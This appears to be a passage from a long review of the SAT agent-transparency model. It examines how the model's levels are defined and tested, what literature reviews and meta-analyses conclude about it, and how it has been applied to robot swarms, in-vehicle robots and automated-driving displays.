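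- "Sniper probably north of road" qualifies what the robot perceives (Level 1).
- "Avoiding valley track; road report 12 hours old" qualifies a reason (Level 2).
- "Arrival 14:20–14:35" qualifies a forecast (Level 3).

An experimenter could then say which of these a display included. "No benefit from uncertainty information" would mean something different for each.

Rauffet (2021), in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, suggests a different division, in which SAT3a shows what the operator stands to gain or lose and SAT3b shows how probable the results are. The idea draws on prospect theory, and Rauffet offers it as a question for future research. A standard formula shows why the two are worth separating:

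$$\text{expected value} = p \times \text{gain} - (1-p) \times \text{loss}$$

Suppose delivering the water adds 10 points, losing the robot subtracts 50, and the chance of success (*p*) is 0.9. The trip is worth 9 − 5 = 4 points. If *p* falls to 0.8, it is worth −2. If *p* stays at 0.9 but losing the robot subtracts 100, it is worth −1. The leader can decide wrongly by misjudging either the probability or the stakes, and a display can include "Level 3 information" while showing only one of them.

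### Separate levels, cumulative tests

The 2018 paper calls the levels independent, but most experimenters have added them in order, so their results can't show whether that is true.

Suppose participants score 60 with Level 1, 60 with Levels 1+2 and 70 with Levels 1+2+3. The forecasts in Level 3 may have produced the gain alone, in which case participants would also score 70 with Levels 1+3. Or forecasts may help only people who know the agent's reasons, which Level 2 provides, in which case they would score 60. An experiment that only adds levels cumulatively can't distinguish these explanations because it never tests Levels 1+3.

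Adding the missing display gives "independent" a meaning that experimenters can test. If *Y* is the average score with each display, they can calculate:

$$\text{interaction} = (Y_{1+2+3} - Y_{1+2}) - (Y_{1+3} - Y_1)$$

The first bracket is the benefit of forecasts to people who know the reasons, and the second is the benefit to people who don't. An interaction of zero means that the benefit of forecasts does not depend on whether people know the reasons. In the example, the interaction would be zero if Levels 1+3 scored 70 and ten points if they scored 60.

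This test needs a fourth group, and each group has to be twice as large to measure the interaction as precisely as a difference between two displays, because the interaction combines four averages instead of two. Adding levels in order takes fewer participants and is reasonable if the question is only whether to extend an existing display.

Skraaning and colleagues also want a baseline in which people receive no transparency information. This is straightforward with a robot that acts on its own, since participants can watch it without a display. It is harder with an agent that gives advice, because advice such as "take ridge road" is already Level 1 information, and removing it would remove the advice. The baseline could be people doing the task without the agent, but then the comparison would also include the value of the advice.

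### Kind or amount?

The word "level" suggests a scale, but the SAT levels are supposed to be *kinds* of information. Chen and colleagues also write that workload should increase "as the level of information increases", where "level" must mean an amount.

Later writers have understood the word "level" in several ways. *A transparency-based action model implemented in a robotic physical trainer* lists the SAT levels alongside another scheme that runs from "low" to "very high" transparency. In that scheme, predicted outcomes first appear at "high", so a forecast counts as more transparency, not just a different kind. The review *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020) describes an "entry phase" followed by a second and third stage, as if an operator moved through the levels in order.

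Displays don't fit neatly on a single scale of transparency. Suppose display A shows two status items and five reasons, and display B shows two status items, one reason and one forecast. B reaches a higher SAT level with less information. Neither is clearly more transparent, because A gives more reasons while B covers more kinds of information.

Experimenters often change the kind and amount of information together. In the ship navigator experiment by van de Merwe and colleagues, the four transparency levels varied both the "amount and type" of information, according to the abstract. When navigators took longer to understand a display that included the system's reasoning, they may have been slowed by the reasoning itself or by having more to look at. A control display with an equal amount of irrelevant detail could separate these two explanations.

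A 2026 experiment at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory gave 24 Army aviators either transparent or opaque displays of the automation's state and rationale, without varying the levels separately. This comparison is practical for deciding whether to install a display that shows both, but it can't establish whether the state (Level 1) or the rationale (Level 2) made the difference.

Rajabiyazdi (2023) summed up the general problem on a slide in the talk *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*: "Transparency is a mess". To compare experiments, Rajabiyazdi counted the types of information that each one added. If A, B and C are types of information, such as the automation's status, then an experiment comparing A with A+B adds one type, as does one comparing A+B with A+B+C. An experiment comparing A with A+B+C adds two.

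This is clearer than comparing experiments by level, because the researcher no longer has to decide whether an arrival time is Level 2 or Level 3. But the researcher still has to decide what counts as one type, and a designer who learns that one more type helps on average would not know which type to add. Experimenters need to report the actual items so that designers can choose.

Chen and colleagues (2014) can reply that they meant designers to choose among the aspects according to the situation. They want the right amount of information at the right time, and they leave open whether the best display depends on the context. This is a fair answer for someone designing a screen. Asking what the agent is doing, why, and what will happen is a good way to notice that information is missing, even if two designers would assign it to different levels.

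Designers can still choose different levels for similar situations. For an urgent decision, the 2014 report suggests Levels 1 and 3, whereas Li and colleagues recommend concise Level 1 cues in time-critical work and would hold Level 3 messages until a quiet moment. The disagreement is partly about wording, since their Level 3 includes plans. But a leader choosing between two roads under fire needs to know immediately that one of them will probably destroy the robot.

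In a 2017 review, Bhaskara found no clear answer on "how much and what type" of information to show. Separating these two questions is useful because adding a reason to RoboLeader's messages and adding the age of that reason had opposite effects, although both additions were Level 2 information.

### From the screen to the operator's head

Chen and colleagues distinguish the SAT levels from the SA levels when they introduce the model, but because the two sets share the same numbering, readers may assume that SAT Level 1 produces SA Level 1, and so on.

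Their account of the ASM robot is less careful. They write that SAT Level 1 information coincides with Endsley's first level because the user needs to *understand* a list of proposed actions, but understanding is Endsley's second level.

Levels of situation awareness (SA) describe what a person knows, but Li and colleagues use them to label individual messages "SA-Level 1" to "SA-Level 3", even though they say explicitly that transparency does not guarantee awareness. In one of their examples, a robot helping with drilling makes a worker's wearable device vibrate when the robot is ready. They describe this as exposing the *robot's* comprehension of the task and label it SA-Level 2.

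These ambiguities matter when experimenters write their questions, because participants can answer some questions just by recalling the display. A participant who has read "Avoiding valley track: rough ground" can explain the change of route by remembering the words "rough ground", and one who has read "arrival 14:35" can repeat the time without projecting anything.

A harder question would require participants to use the information. The experimenter could ask whether the robot would still avoid the track if engineers levelled it, or whether its battery would last for the trip home when the screen shows a forecast only for the outward trip. A display that improves answers to such questions has probably improved understanding.

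One purpose of Level 3 is to spare operators the work of projection, and an operator with a reliable forecast may not need to make their own. But the ability to project matters when the forecast is wrong, which is also when a supervisor is most useful.

The charge of conceptual overreach is strongest against the model's claims about the effects of transparency. The levels list things to display, but Chen and colleagues (2014) expect a display that follows them to improve awareness, calibrate trust and raise performance. In their discussion of robots, Skraaning and colleagues point out that trust depends on many things unrelated to what a machine discloses. The SAT lists can be a good guide to what to display even if some of these effects don't appear.

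### A hundred robots

Swarms make it harder still to say what belongs at each level, because it is no longer obvious who the agent is. In *Transparency*, Roundtree and colleagues (2019) examined the problems of applying transparency criteria from other human–machine systems to swarms. Earlier research on swarm transparency had assumed perfect communication, which they argue real swarms won't have because people can't process information from so many robots, the swarm's behaviour emerges differently in different environments, and bandwidth is limited.

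Suppose 100 robots are searching a valley, and each reports the six items in the table above. At one second per item, the operator would need ten minutes to read a single update, and much of it would be out of date by the end. The designer has to summarize, but even a simple summary like "80 robots searching, 20 returning" omits which robots are returning.

SAT Level 2, which covers the agent's reasoning, is harder to apply to a robot swarm. Each robot might follow simple rules, such as staying near its neighbours and avoiding steep ground. When the swarm meets a hill, it splits in two, although no robot decided that it should. The split results from how the rules interact with the hill, so an accurate report of every robot's reasoning would not explain it. The explanation has to come from something that can observe or model the whole swarm.

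Level 3 projections may be easier to make for a swarm as a whole than for its individual robots. For example, a forecast that the swarm will finish searching by noon can be accurate even if nobody can predict where a particular robot will be. Describing a swarm display as "Level 3" is therefore incomplete unless the designer specifies whether the projections cover the individual robots or the group.

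A later paper from Roundtree's group, *Human collective visualization transparency* (2020), starts from the definition by Chen and colleagues but adds roles and interactions to what an operator should comprehend. It also requires the information to be easy to use, and warns that a display will hinder the team if operators lack controls that effectively influence the collective. These additions cover some of what the 2014 lists leave out, but they make the definition harder to turn into a checklist.

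In *Human-Swarm-Teaming Transparency and Trust Architecture*, Hepworth, Baxter and colleagues call transparency a "widely used but poorly defined term" in explainable AI and divide it into interpretability, explainability and predictability rather than numbered levels. These names are an improvement because they don't imply that one property is a greater degree of another. But they wouldn't settle every case in the table. The robot's record of late arrivals in mud helps explain its choice of road and predict when it will arrive, so it would still fit under both explainability and predictability.

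## What the literature reviews conclude about the model

Laboratories have put different information under the same SAT level, so the results of their experiments are hard to combine. Several reviewers have tried anyway. Most reviews of whether transparent displays help people were encouraging, with one important exception, but the reviewers who asked whether the SAT model correctly predicts *how* the displays help were not convinced.

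### Five studies and a warning

For the 2017 Australian review, Bhaskara found only five studies that compared levels of transparency and measured the effects on operators. All five came from Army-led research. They were the second ASM experiment, the Plan A experiment, a similar experiment by Stowers and colleagues, the RoboLeader work, and a 2015 study by Wright and colleagues in which participants chose routes for a simulated squad. Only the first three used the SAT model to define their levels.

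Bhaskara concludes that showing an agent's reasons generally improved performance, but that the fullest display was not always best. RoboLeader's users accepted more wrong advice when they also saw the age of its information. In one of the squad experiments, people who saw predictions as well as reasons used more fuel than people who saw only reasons, though less than people who saw neither.

The other evidence for this warning is weaker. Bhaskara takes the ASM results to suggest that too much information may overwhelm people, because awareness improved when the display added predictions but not when it also added uncertainty information. But scores on those two displays did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that adding uncertainty information did any harm.

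The warning is also about the amount of information, not SAT Level 3. To compare the studies, Bhaskara relabelled their displays "low", "medium", "high" and "very high". The "high" displays added predicted outcomes in three of the studies, uncertainty in the Plan A experiment, and the age of a report in the RoboLeader work.

In the Plan A experiment, the fullest display was the best, by a wider margin than the figures for proper use alone show. Level 3 information barely affected how often people accepted the agent's good plans, but it helped them catch bad ones. Bhaskara reports that people correctly rejected 67% of the agent's wrong plans when they saw its reasons, 12 points more than without them, and 81% when they also saw Level 3 information. Since Plan A was right in five missions out of eight, total accuracy works out at about 68% with the basic display, 80% with reasons and 86% with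 all three levels.

*Agent Transparency: A Review of Current Theory and Evidence*, a 2020 journal review by Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft, covered five experiments. Van de Merwe and colleagues summarize its findings as "emerging" evidence that transparency leads to more accurate use of automation, with hints of better situation awareness. One study found a possible increase in mental workload, measured by pupil size. More transparency did not consistently improve performance.

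### Seventeen studies from 1,575 papers

The 2022 review by van de Merwe and colleagues is more systematic. They followed PRISMA, a protocol under which reviewers set their search terms and selection rules in advance so that others can check them. They searched three databases for peer-reviewed work published between January 2000 and January 2021, screened 1,575 papers by title and abstract, read 59 in full, and kept 17. All 17 are experimental studies in safety-critical fields, and the oldest dates from 2014.

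They grouped the results by what participants had to do:

| Participants' task | Studies | Effect of more transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to an agent's proposals | 6 | Usually better decisions about which proposals to accept; no change in workload; mixed effects on speed |
| Supervise automation and step in when necessary | 5 | Mostly better performance, with some gains in awareness and lower workload |
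| Only monitor automation | 6 | Unclear, partly because few of the studies measured performance |

Van de Merwe and colleagues call the overall trend beneficial. Only two of the 17 studies found a higher workload, and none found less accurate decisions.

That last result depends on which studies the review included. None of the tasks it describes matches the RoboLeader convoy or the squad's route, the two cases in which Bhaskara found that people did worse with the fullest display. The search may have missed these studies because it covered only keywords. The review also excluded technical reports, where Wright and colleagues gave their full account of the RoboLeader experiments.

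Another limitation is that the review mostly counts how many studies found an effect, because many of them didn't report enough statistics to combine their results. Counting can hide a real benefit. Suppose a display improves accuracy by 0.4 standard deviations and each experiment compares two groups of 20 people. Only about one experiment in four would find a significant difference, so a reviewer who counted results would find that most experiments showed no significant benefit.

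The review supports few conclusions about the SAT model in particular. Eight of the 17 studies used it, one used Lyons's model, and eight drew on various sources. Van de Merwe and colleagues did not compare the SAT studies with the others. Some of the clearest gains in supervision were among nuclear operators, whose displays did not follow the SAT model. The talking robot, which critics of the model count as a test of it, increased workload and did not improve awareness or performance.

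Later researchers sometimes summarize the reviews a little too favourably. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites them for the claim that transparency can help people use automation more accurately without slowing them down. But among the studies that timed responses to proposals, van de Merwe and colleagues found that people became faster in two and slower in one, with no difference in another.

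### Verification and validation

In the 2020 Idaho National Laboratory report, Skraaning and colleagues asked the narrower question of whether the SAT model had been proven as a framework for designing displays. They concluded that it would be "premature" to accept the model as either verified or validated.

Verification means checking whether displays follow the model, and validation means checking whether the model's predictions come true. The two are easy to confuse because a successful experiment can seem to support whatever the experimenters say they tested.

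Suppose a laboratory builds a "Level 3" display for the supply robot, but it adds only "Avoiding valley track: rough ground", which is a reason and not a forecast. If squad leaders make better decisions with this display, it is a good display, but the experiment provides no evidence for or against showing forecasts, whether or not their decisions improve. Failed verification therefore weakens both favourable and unfavourable results.

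Verification also requires a precise specification. The lists in the 2014 report overlap, so they don't provide one, and laboratories can't fix that by applying the model more carefully.

Skraaning and colleagues assessed the evidence for each benefit the model predicts. Support was strongest for task performance and trust, but even this was "fickle". Performance did not always improve from one level to the next, and trust increased in only part of the data from the Plan A experiment. Effects on workload were mostly weak or insignificant. Evidence on situation awareness, the concept the model is based on, was sparse.

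Their own evidence was also thin. They list five publications without describing a search, and two of the five mainly summarize experiments published elsewhere. The list leaves out the IMPACT follow-up and the helicopter experiment, both published in the same year, and most of the Australian vehicle experiments came later. They also credit the model to the US Air Force Research Laboratory, but it came from the Army Research Laboratory. This error doesn't affect their argument, but it might mislead a reader trying to trace the research.

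Another 2020 review, by Rajabiyazdi and Jamieson, reached a similar conclusion. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, it examined five experiments, two of which also appear in the journal review by Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft, and judged attempts to validate four transparency models largely incomplete or inconclusive. Jamieson also co-wrote the Idaho report, so the conclusions of that report and this review are not independent.

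### Why the same results lead to different verdicts

The favourable and sceptical reviewers mostly agree about what happened in the experiments. They disagree about the model because they use the results to answer different questions:

| Result | Does transparency help people? | Does the SAT model predict how? |
|---|---|---|
| Workload usually does not rise | Yes, since the benefits cost operators little effort | Not quite, since the 2014 report expected a rise |
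| Nuclear operators did better with more transparent displays in two experiments | Yes | No evidence either way, since the displays did not follow the model |
| People judged Plan A more accurately with all three levels than with Level 1 | Yes | Some support, but other ways of dividing the information would predict it too |
| RoboLeader's users caught fewer mistakes when they saw the age of its information | Not always | Hard to tell, since the age could belong at Level 2 or Level 3 |

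The most striking result is that extra information doesn't increase operators' workload, which is good news for designers. It counts only mildly against the model's predictions, because Chen and colleagues also suggested that good graphics and ready-made forecasts could save effort.

The sceptics' standard is fair for the model's claims about trust, awareness and performance, but it may be too strict for a designer who only wants a list of things to consider showing. Even that designer has more reason to rely on the general finding that explanations often help than on the division into three levels.

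### What the pooled numbers show

A meta-analysis avoids the problem with counting by combining the size of each study's effect, whether or not it was significant. The largest on this topic is Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023), in *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*. It covered 81 studies, according to a comparison of reviews by Rajabiyazdi. Short (2026), in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, a thesis that Wickens co-advised, gives its main results. The figures are presumably in standard deviations:

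| Effect of adding or increasing transparency | Overall | Routine work | When the automation fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | +0.81 | +0.72 | +1.12 |
| Dependence on the automation | +0.45 | +0.22 | +0.92 |
| Errors | −0.99 | −1.02 | −0.44 |

These benefits are large. Errors fell by about one standard deviation, much more than the improvement of 0.3 to 0.4 in telling right advice from wrong that Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft found among 131 students.

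The results for failures are more worrying. Under the SAT model, transparency should help people see when an agent is unreliable and trust it less. In these results, trust and dependence rose most when the automation failed, and errors fell by less than half as much as in routine work. This resembles the Australian students' readiness to agree with the Recommender. The increase in trust and dependence isn't proof of overtrust, because people may also depend on the parts of a failing system that still work, and errors did fall.

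The meta-analysis also covers much more than the SAT model. According to Short, transparency could mean an explanation of how the system works, a rating of the system's confidence, or the raw data behind its conclusion. Averaging these can't show which one a designer should choose.

Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, was much less favourable and could not conclude from ten comparable studies that transparency improves task performance on average.

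In the 2023 talk, Rajabiyazdi explained how experiments were selected for the University of Toronto thesis behind this result. A search and a check of reference lists found 46 experiments that met the criteria, which included random assignment and a situation involving uncertainty and vulnerability. Thirty of these measured task performance. Rajabiyazdi then separated out the experiments that added only one type of information, which left few studies in each comparison.

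The calculation used a random-effects model, which assumes that transparency really does help more in some settings than in others. In the standard version, the average effect is:

$$\bar{d} = \frac{\sum w_i d_i}{\sum w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{v_i + \tau^2}$$

Here *d* is the effect in one study, in standard deviations, and *v* is the uncertainty (variance) in that estimate, which is smaller for larger studies. *τ*² measures how much the true effect varies between settings. Precise studies get more weight, but the weights become more equal when *τ*² is large, because even a huge study covers only one setting.

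How much the effect of transparency varies between settings matters to a designer as much as the average effect. Suppose ten studies give an average benefit of 0.3 with a standard error of 0.12, and the true effects have a standard deviation (*τ*) of 0.4. The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about 0.06 to 0.54, so transparency helps on average. But the prediction interval, the range in which the effect in a new setting will probably fall, runs from about −0.66 to 1.26, so the next display might help a great deal or do real harm.

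These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the concern behind Rajabiyazdi's broader conclusion that there is "little evidence" that transparency is a generalizable principle. According to a summary published by the talk's host, TorCHI, different ways of implementing transparency have produced contradictory results even in similar contexts.

A benefit may still exist, even though the analysis of ten studies did not establish one. Rajabiyazdi had not yet pooled the effects on trust, workload and situation awareness, or assessed the quality of the studies and the risk of publication bias, which arises when researchers publish successes more readily than failures. Jamieson was one of Rajabiyazdi's mentors, so this work comes from the same circle as the earlier sceptical reviews, although it uses a different method.

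The two meta-analyses may conflict less than they seem. Sargent and colleagues combined many kinds of transparency, and displays that add several kinds of information at once may well have larger effects than displays that add one. Rajabiyazdi's comparison is closer to the test the SAT model needs, since it estimates the effect of a single addition. Neither analysis gives a separate result for SAT Level 1, 2 or 3.

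### Gaps that more reviewing won't fill

In *Understanding automation transparency and its adaptive design implications in safety–critical systems* (*Safety Science*, April 2025), Saghafian, Vatn and colleagues reviewed 14 empirical papers. They found mixed results and a shift in emphasis from displays that always show a lot to "adaptive" displays that change with the person's needs. This is a shift in what researchers recommend, not evidence that adaptive displays work better. The review used a database from a search in November 2022, according to Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025) in *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, so it missed most of the Australian experiments.

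Some of the missing evidence concerns the effects of individual levels. In 2017 Bhaskara pointed out that nobody had tested the suggestion that an operator short of time might need only Levels 1 and 3. In 2022 van de Merwe and colleagues found that all of the 17 studies they reviewed had compared displays that added information cumulatively, so pooling the results can't isolate the effect of a single level.

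Reviewers also know little about why transparency helps when it does. Bhaskara wanted researchers to measure the accuracy of operators' mental models, or their understanding of how the agent works. Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 studies, only five of which measured situation awareness, workload and performance together. They did not require studies to measure trust and excluded any that measured only trust, although calibrated trust is central to the SAT model.

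There is better evidence that awareness and performance are correlated in general. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between them. However, skilled people may be better at both, so the association doesn't establish that a display that raises awareness will also raise performance. In the first RoboLeader experiment, the people who made the best decisions did not have the best awareness.

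Professionals are also scarce in this research. Twelve of the 17 studies used people without relevant expertise, mostly students and local volunteers. Four used experts, but in two of those the "experts" were ordinary car drivers. Of the other two, one tested nuclear operators and one tested airline pilots.

None of the 17 studies observed people in the field. Van de Merwe and colleagues would have accepted research in working environments, but every study they found took place in a controlled setting. An experiment lasting an hour or two can show whether people understand a new display, but not whether a navigator still reads the explanations after six months in which the ship has never made a mistake.

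## Use of the model in automated driving

Two of those 17 studies put ordinary drivers in the supervisory role that military operators had in the SAT model. An IMPACT operator is trained, sits in front of the display and supervises as a main task, whereas a driver may know little about the automation, be reading a book, and have only seconds to act.

Researchers have used the model's definition of transparency, and sometimes its levels, to design windscreen displays, talking robots and requests for the driver to take the wheel. They have rarely tested whether each level helps a driver.

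### What a driver has to catch up on

Most of this work concerns conditionally automated cars, which drive themselves in some conditions and ask the driver to take over in others. (Engineers call this "Level 3" automation, which has nothing to do with SA Level 3 or SAT Level 3.)

*Augmented Reality Interface Design for Autonomous Driving* (Pokam Meguia, Chauvin and Debernard, 2015) describes two moments when the driver of an autonomous car needs its display: when checking that the car is behaving properly, and when the car asks the driver to take over. A driver who takes over has to regain awareness of the road as well as the car. The SAT levels cover only the agent, so they leave out the information this driver needs about the road.

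Drivers also have little time to take over. Pfeifer, Pomiersky and Remlinger (2022), in *Situation Awareness Management for Driver Take Over from Level 4*, give the take-over period for these cars as 7 to 15 seconds. In the first RoboLeader experiment, people took about 7.5 seconds to judge a single detour, and a car at 110 km/h travels about 230 metres in that time.

A driver who is busy with something else may experience a sudden peak in workload when a takeover request arrives, according to the review *Human-Vehicle Interaction to Support Driver's Situation Awareness in Automated Vehicles*. A display that explains everything at that moment adds to that workload.

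### Transparency principles on a windscreen

The 2015 paper set out the plan for a French project, whose partners included Renault, to design an augmented-reality display that draws graphics over the driver's view of the road. Pokam Meguia did this doctoral work at the research institute IRT SystemX, which describes the work's aim as finding the most relevant information to show a driver.

The designers first used cognitive work analysis to analyse what driving requires. They then planned to sort the information by four functions that a machine can take over from a person, a scheme they credit to Parasuraman. In *Designing Human-Machine Interface for Autonomous Vehicles*, Debernard, Chauvin and colleagues (2016) applied the approach to changing lanes. The table gives an invented lane-change message and the closest SAT level for each function.

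| Function | What the windscreen might show | Closest SAT level |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Outlines around the vehicles the car has detected | 1 |
| Information analysis | "Truck ahead is slow. Gap on left is long enough." | 2 |
| Decision-making | "Plan: overtake truck" | 1 |
| Action execution | "Changing lane now" | 1 |

The project drew on the SAT model only loosely. The 2015 plan quotes Chen and colleagues' definition of transparency and bases its questions about what drivers should perceive, understand and project on Endsley's three levels, but it does not organize the display by SAT level. For the later experiment, the designers apparently took their transparency principles from Lyons's model, since the only display that van de Merwe and colleagues' review describes as based on that model matches theirs. Their display showed when autonomous mode was available, what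 the car was doing and why, and what it had detected.

*Principles of transparency for autonomous vehicles* (Pokam Meguia, Debernard and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with 45 participants that evaluated five displays with different combinations of the four functions. The team measured situation awareness, discomfort and preference.

The results were inconsistent. *Principles of transparency for autonomous vehicles* reports that a display with no transparency did not help people understand their surroundings, and that information acquisition and action execution were "quite necessary". Participants preferred the display with high transparency. The team called for more analysis before drawing final conclusions.

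Both functions that seemed necessary correspond roughly to SAT Level 1, since they show what the car detects and what it is doing. The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that drivers also need reasons and forecasts, even if they like having them, but it isn't strong evidence against the idea either. Four functions allow 16 combinations, and with only five displays, researchers can at best separate the functions' effects by assuming that no function changes the usefulness of another. That assumption is doubtful, because "changing lane now" makes more sense to someone who can see that the car has detected the truck.

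Other windscreen displays have done better. In *Catch My Drift*, Lindemann, Lee and Rigoll (2018) report that an explanatory display raised drivers' situation awareness in highly automated driving. The University of Glasgow's *New research probes effectiveness of AR to improve self-driving car safety* says that eye-catching windscreen graphics could help people stay aware of the road while using entertainment apps, but that poor designs could overwhelm them at critical moments.

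### A robot that says "Oops"

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2022) at Tongji University in Shanghai used the SAT levels to decide what a small robot on the dashboard should say. *Design of Proactive Interaction for In-Vehicle Robots Based on Transparency* describes their test of the robot with 30 drivers in a simulator. The participants drove the car themselves, so the robot was an assistant rather than the driver of an automated car.

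Each person did two tasks. In one, the robot announced a phone call. In the other, it warned the driver about speeding. The researchers assigned its messages to levels as follows:

| Level assigned | Phone call | Speeding |
|---|---|---|
| 1, perception | "Ring" | "Oops" |
| 2, comprehension | "Wang is calling you" | "The speed limit ahead is 60 km/h, you have exceeded the speed limit" |
| 3, projection | "Would you like to answer" | "Slow down please" |

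In the phone task, half the drivers heard all three messages and half heard only the last two. Hearing the word "Ring" made drivers happier and lowered their reported workload, but they also looked at the robot for longer (3.9 seconds instead of 1.7) and held their lane less steadily.

In the speeding task, one group of ten heard the Level 2 and Level 3 messages, with a frightened face on the robot's screen. A second group also saw a speed-limit symbol on the screen, which the researchers counted as Level 3. A third group heard "Oops" first. Both additions made lane keeping worse, and the symbol also raised workload.

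The differences in lane keeping were statistically significant but small. If the printed units are right, each addition increased the typical sideways variation by about 6 centimetres. An analysis of 30 people in three groups should have 27 error degrees of freedom (the number of people minus the number of groups), but the paper reports values from 18 to 55 for the speeding task. Some measurements may be missing, and some analyses may count the same person more than once, which would make the results look more certain than they are.

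Wang and colleagues conclude that drivers need different amounts of transparency in different tasks, and less in critical situations. But in both tasks, drivers drove most steadily with the version that gave the least information. Every driver heard a Level 2 and a Level 3 message, so the experiment can't show whether either was useful. It mainly shows that an exclamation or an extra symbol can distract someone who is steering.

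The level labels have also changed meaning. A SAT Level 3 message would be a forecast, such as "at this speed you will reach the bend in five seconds", but "Slow down please" is an instruction. A driver may well find an instruction more useful, but its success would not show whether forecasts help.

During the design stage, people who received only the Level 3 message assumed that the robot had perceived and understood the situation. "Slow down please", for example, implies that the robot has noticed the speed. A short message can therefore convey more than one level of the SAT model, although the driver can't tell from it whether the robot has read the speed limit correctly.

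In a follow-up, *Multimodal Warnings Design for In-Vehicle Robots under Driving Safety Scenarios*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) treated the three levels as successive moments in a warning. They compared the same three kinds of speeding message, then varied the robot's facial expression and speaking speed. Safety and workload were best with a negative expression at Level 2 and speech at 345 words a minute at Levels 2 and 3. That is more than twice the speed of ordinary English conversation, but the messages were presumably in Chinese, so the figure may not apply to other languages.

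### Explanations on request

Letting drivers ask for more information is another way to limit what they have to take in. *The Effects of Transparency and Reliability of In-Vehicle Intelligent Agents* (Zang and Jeon, 2022) tested this in a simulated conditionally automated car, with a humanoid robot as the agent. A "push" agent gave its message and the reasons together, while a "pull" agent gave only the message, such as "Please take over", and explained if the driver said "more information".

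The researchers analysed data from 25 students. For 13 of them the agent's information was always accurate, and for the other 12 it was accurate 60% of the time. Everyone drove with the push agent and then with the pull agent.

Students could ask for an explanation ten times in a drive but averaged about two requests, whether or not the agent was reliable. The Australian students asked for the fuller display on about 40% of missions, so people may be even less willing to ask while a car is moving. 84% of the students in the driving study preferred the push agent, and one of them said asking took too much time.

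Take-over time and situation awareness did not differ between the two agents. With the reliable agent, drivers swerved harder during take-overs after push messages, but this was one of about a dozen measures of how they took over. If those measures were independent, chance alone would produce at least one such interaction about 46% of the time. The fixed order also makes the comparison less certain, because students had already heard the explanations once before they used the pull agent.

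Worryingly, students trusted an agent that was wrong 40% of the time about as much as one that was always right, although those with the unreliable agent knew less about their surroundings (they answered 64% of SA Level 1 questions correctly, compared with 81%). Under the SAT model, a transparent agent should have helped them notice the difference. Zang and Jeon suggest that newcomers to the simulator began with high trust, or that the agent's warnings about its own malfunctions reduced the effect of its errors. With only 12 or 13 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a real drop in trust.

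A later experiment, *When more is less* (2025), varied how much an agent told 48 drivers in a conditionally automated car. It tested low, medium and high transparency with both a reliable and an unreliable agent. Transparency affected how quickly drivers took over, how well they kept their lane and how smoothly they drove. These measures of driving behaviour are more relevant to safety than a preference rating.

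### An assistant with part of the driver's job

Kridalukmana, Lu and Naderpour (2020), in *A Supportive Situation Awareness Model for Human-Autonomy Teaming in Collaborative Driving*, changed the theory to fit cars. They argue that existing accounts of situation awareness in teams assume members who each have some goals of their own. Two soldiers may both want to set up camp on a hill, for example, while each also has a separate mission. A driver-assistance system has only goals that the driver has delegated to it:

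$$G_{\text{driver}} \cap G_{\text{car}} = G_{\text{car}}$$

The car shares all its goals with the driver. The driver wants to choose a route, overtake, stay in lane and avoid collisions, and the car handles only some of these. The car may also have sub-goals that serve the delegated ones, such as watching the driver's eyes for signs of inattention.

The formula is too simple for some cars, because the driver and the car can have conflicting goals. For example, a driver who is late for a flight may want to exceed the speed limit while the car tries to prevent it. The driver then needs to know which goal the car is pursuing.

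The model's practical contribution is a plan for what to show when time is short. Kridalukmana and colleagues point out that a driver may not be able to absorb even all the SAT Level 1 information in a brief situation. They therefore sort information by the time available:

| Time available | Information to show | Closest SAT levels |
|---|---|---|
| Little | The car's decision and current task; whether it has recognized the most important object; how likely it is to fail | 1 and 3 |
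| Some | Also other objects, changes of plan, recommendations and confirmations | Mostly 1 |
| Plenty | Also its processing and reasoning, and matters such as hardware faults or the weather | Mostly 2 |

One example is a traffic light that the car can't read. If there is a vehicle in front, the car may respond correctly by following it. If there is no vehicle in front, the car keeps going, because stopping at every unreadable light would cause trouble for other road users. A driver who sees only "keep moving" may assume that the light is green. A traffic-light icon that stays grey until the car recognizes the colour would show the problem at a glance.

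Leaving the reasoning until last matches the suggestion in the 2014 Army report that Levels 1 and 3 may be enough under time pressure. The plan is only a proposal, since Kridalukmana and colleagues work through examples but don't test it on drivers.

### Braking for a pedestrian the driver can't see

In a Munich thesis, Wiegand studied how to explain the manoeuvres a connected car makes in response to something outside the driver's view. For example, a roadside camera might warn a self-driving car travelling at 50 km/h that a pedestrian is about to step out from behind a parked van 19 metres ahead, while the driver sees an empty road.

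The car brakes hard, slowing by 7 metres per second every second. With *v* as its speed in metres per second and *a* as its deceleration, its stopping time and distance are:

$$t = \frac{v}{a} = \frac{13.9}{7} \approx 2.0 \text{ s}, \qquad d = \frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{13.9^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 13.8 \text{ m}$$

It therefore stops about five metres short of the pedestrian. A spoken explanation at each SAT level might be:

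| SAT level | Message | Time to say at 150 words a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Braking." | 0.4 seconds |
| 2 | "Pedestrian behind parked van, about to cross." | 2.8 seconds |
| 3 | "Stopping in two seconds, five metres short." | 2.8 seconds |

The full message takes six seconds, so it would end four seconds after the car had stopped. Even at 345 words a minute, it would take 2.6 seconds.

If an automated car has two seconds to explain why it is braking for a pedestrian the driver has not seen, the most useful word is "pedestrian", from the Level 2 message. The main risk in that time is that the driver sees an empty road, takes the braking for a fault and presses the accelerator. "Braking, pedestrian" takes less than a second to say and gives the driver a reason not to accelerate. The Level 1 message, "braking", adds little on its own because the driver can already feel it, and the Level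 3 forecast comes too late to help. Zang and Jeon cite a driving study by Koo and colleagues that is consistent with this, in which people drove more safely when the car explained both what it was doing and why.

So Levels 1 and 3 are not always the right pair for an urgent situation. Kridalukmana and colleagues could correctly reply that the pedestrian would appear anyway, as the "most important object" in their plan. This is another case of one item fitting two levels, because the pedestrian is both something the car has detected and the car's reason for braking.

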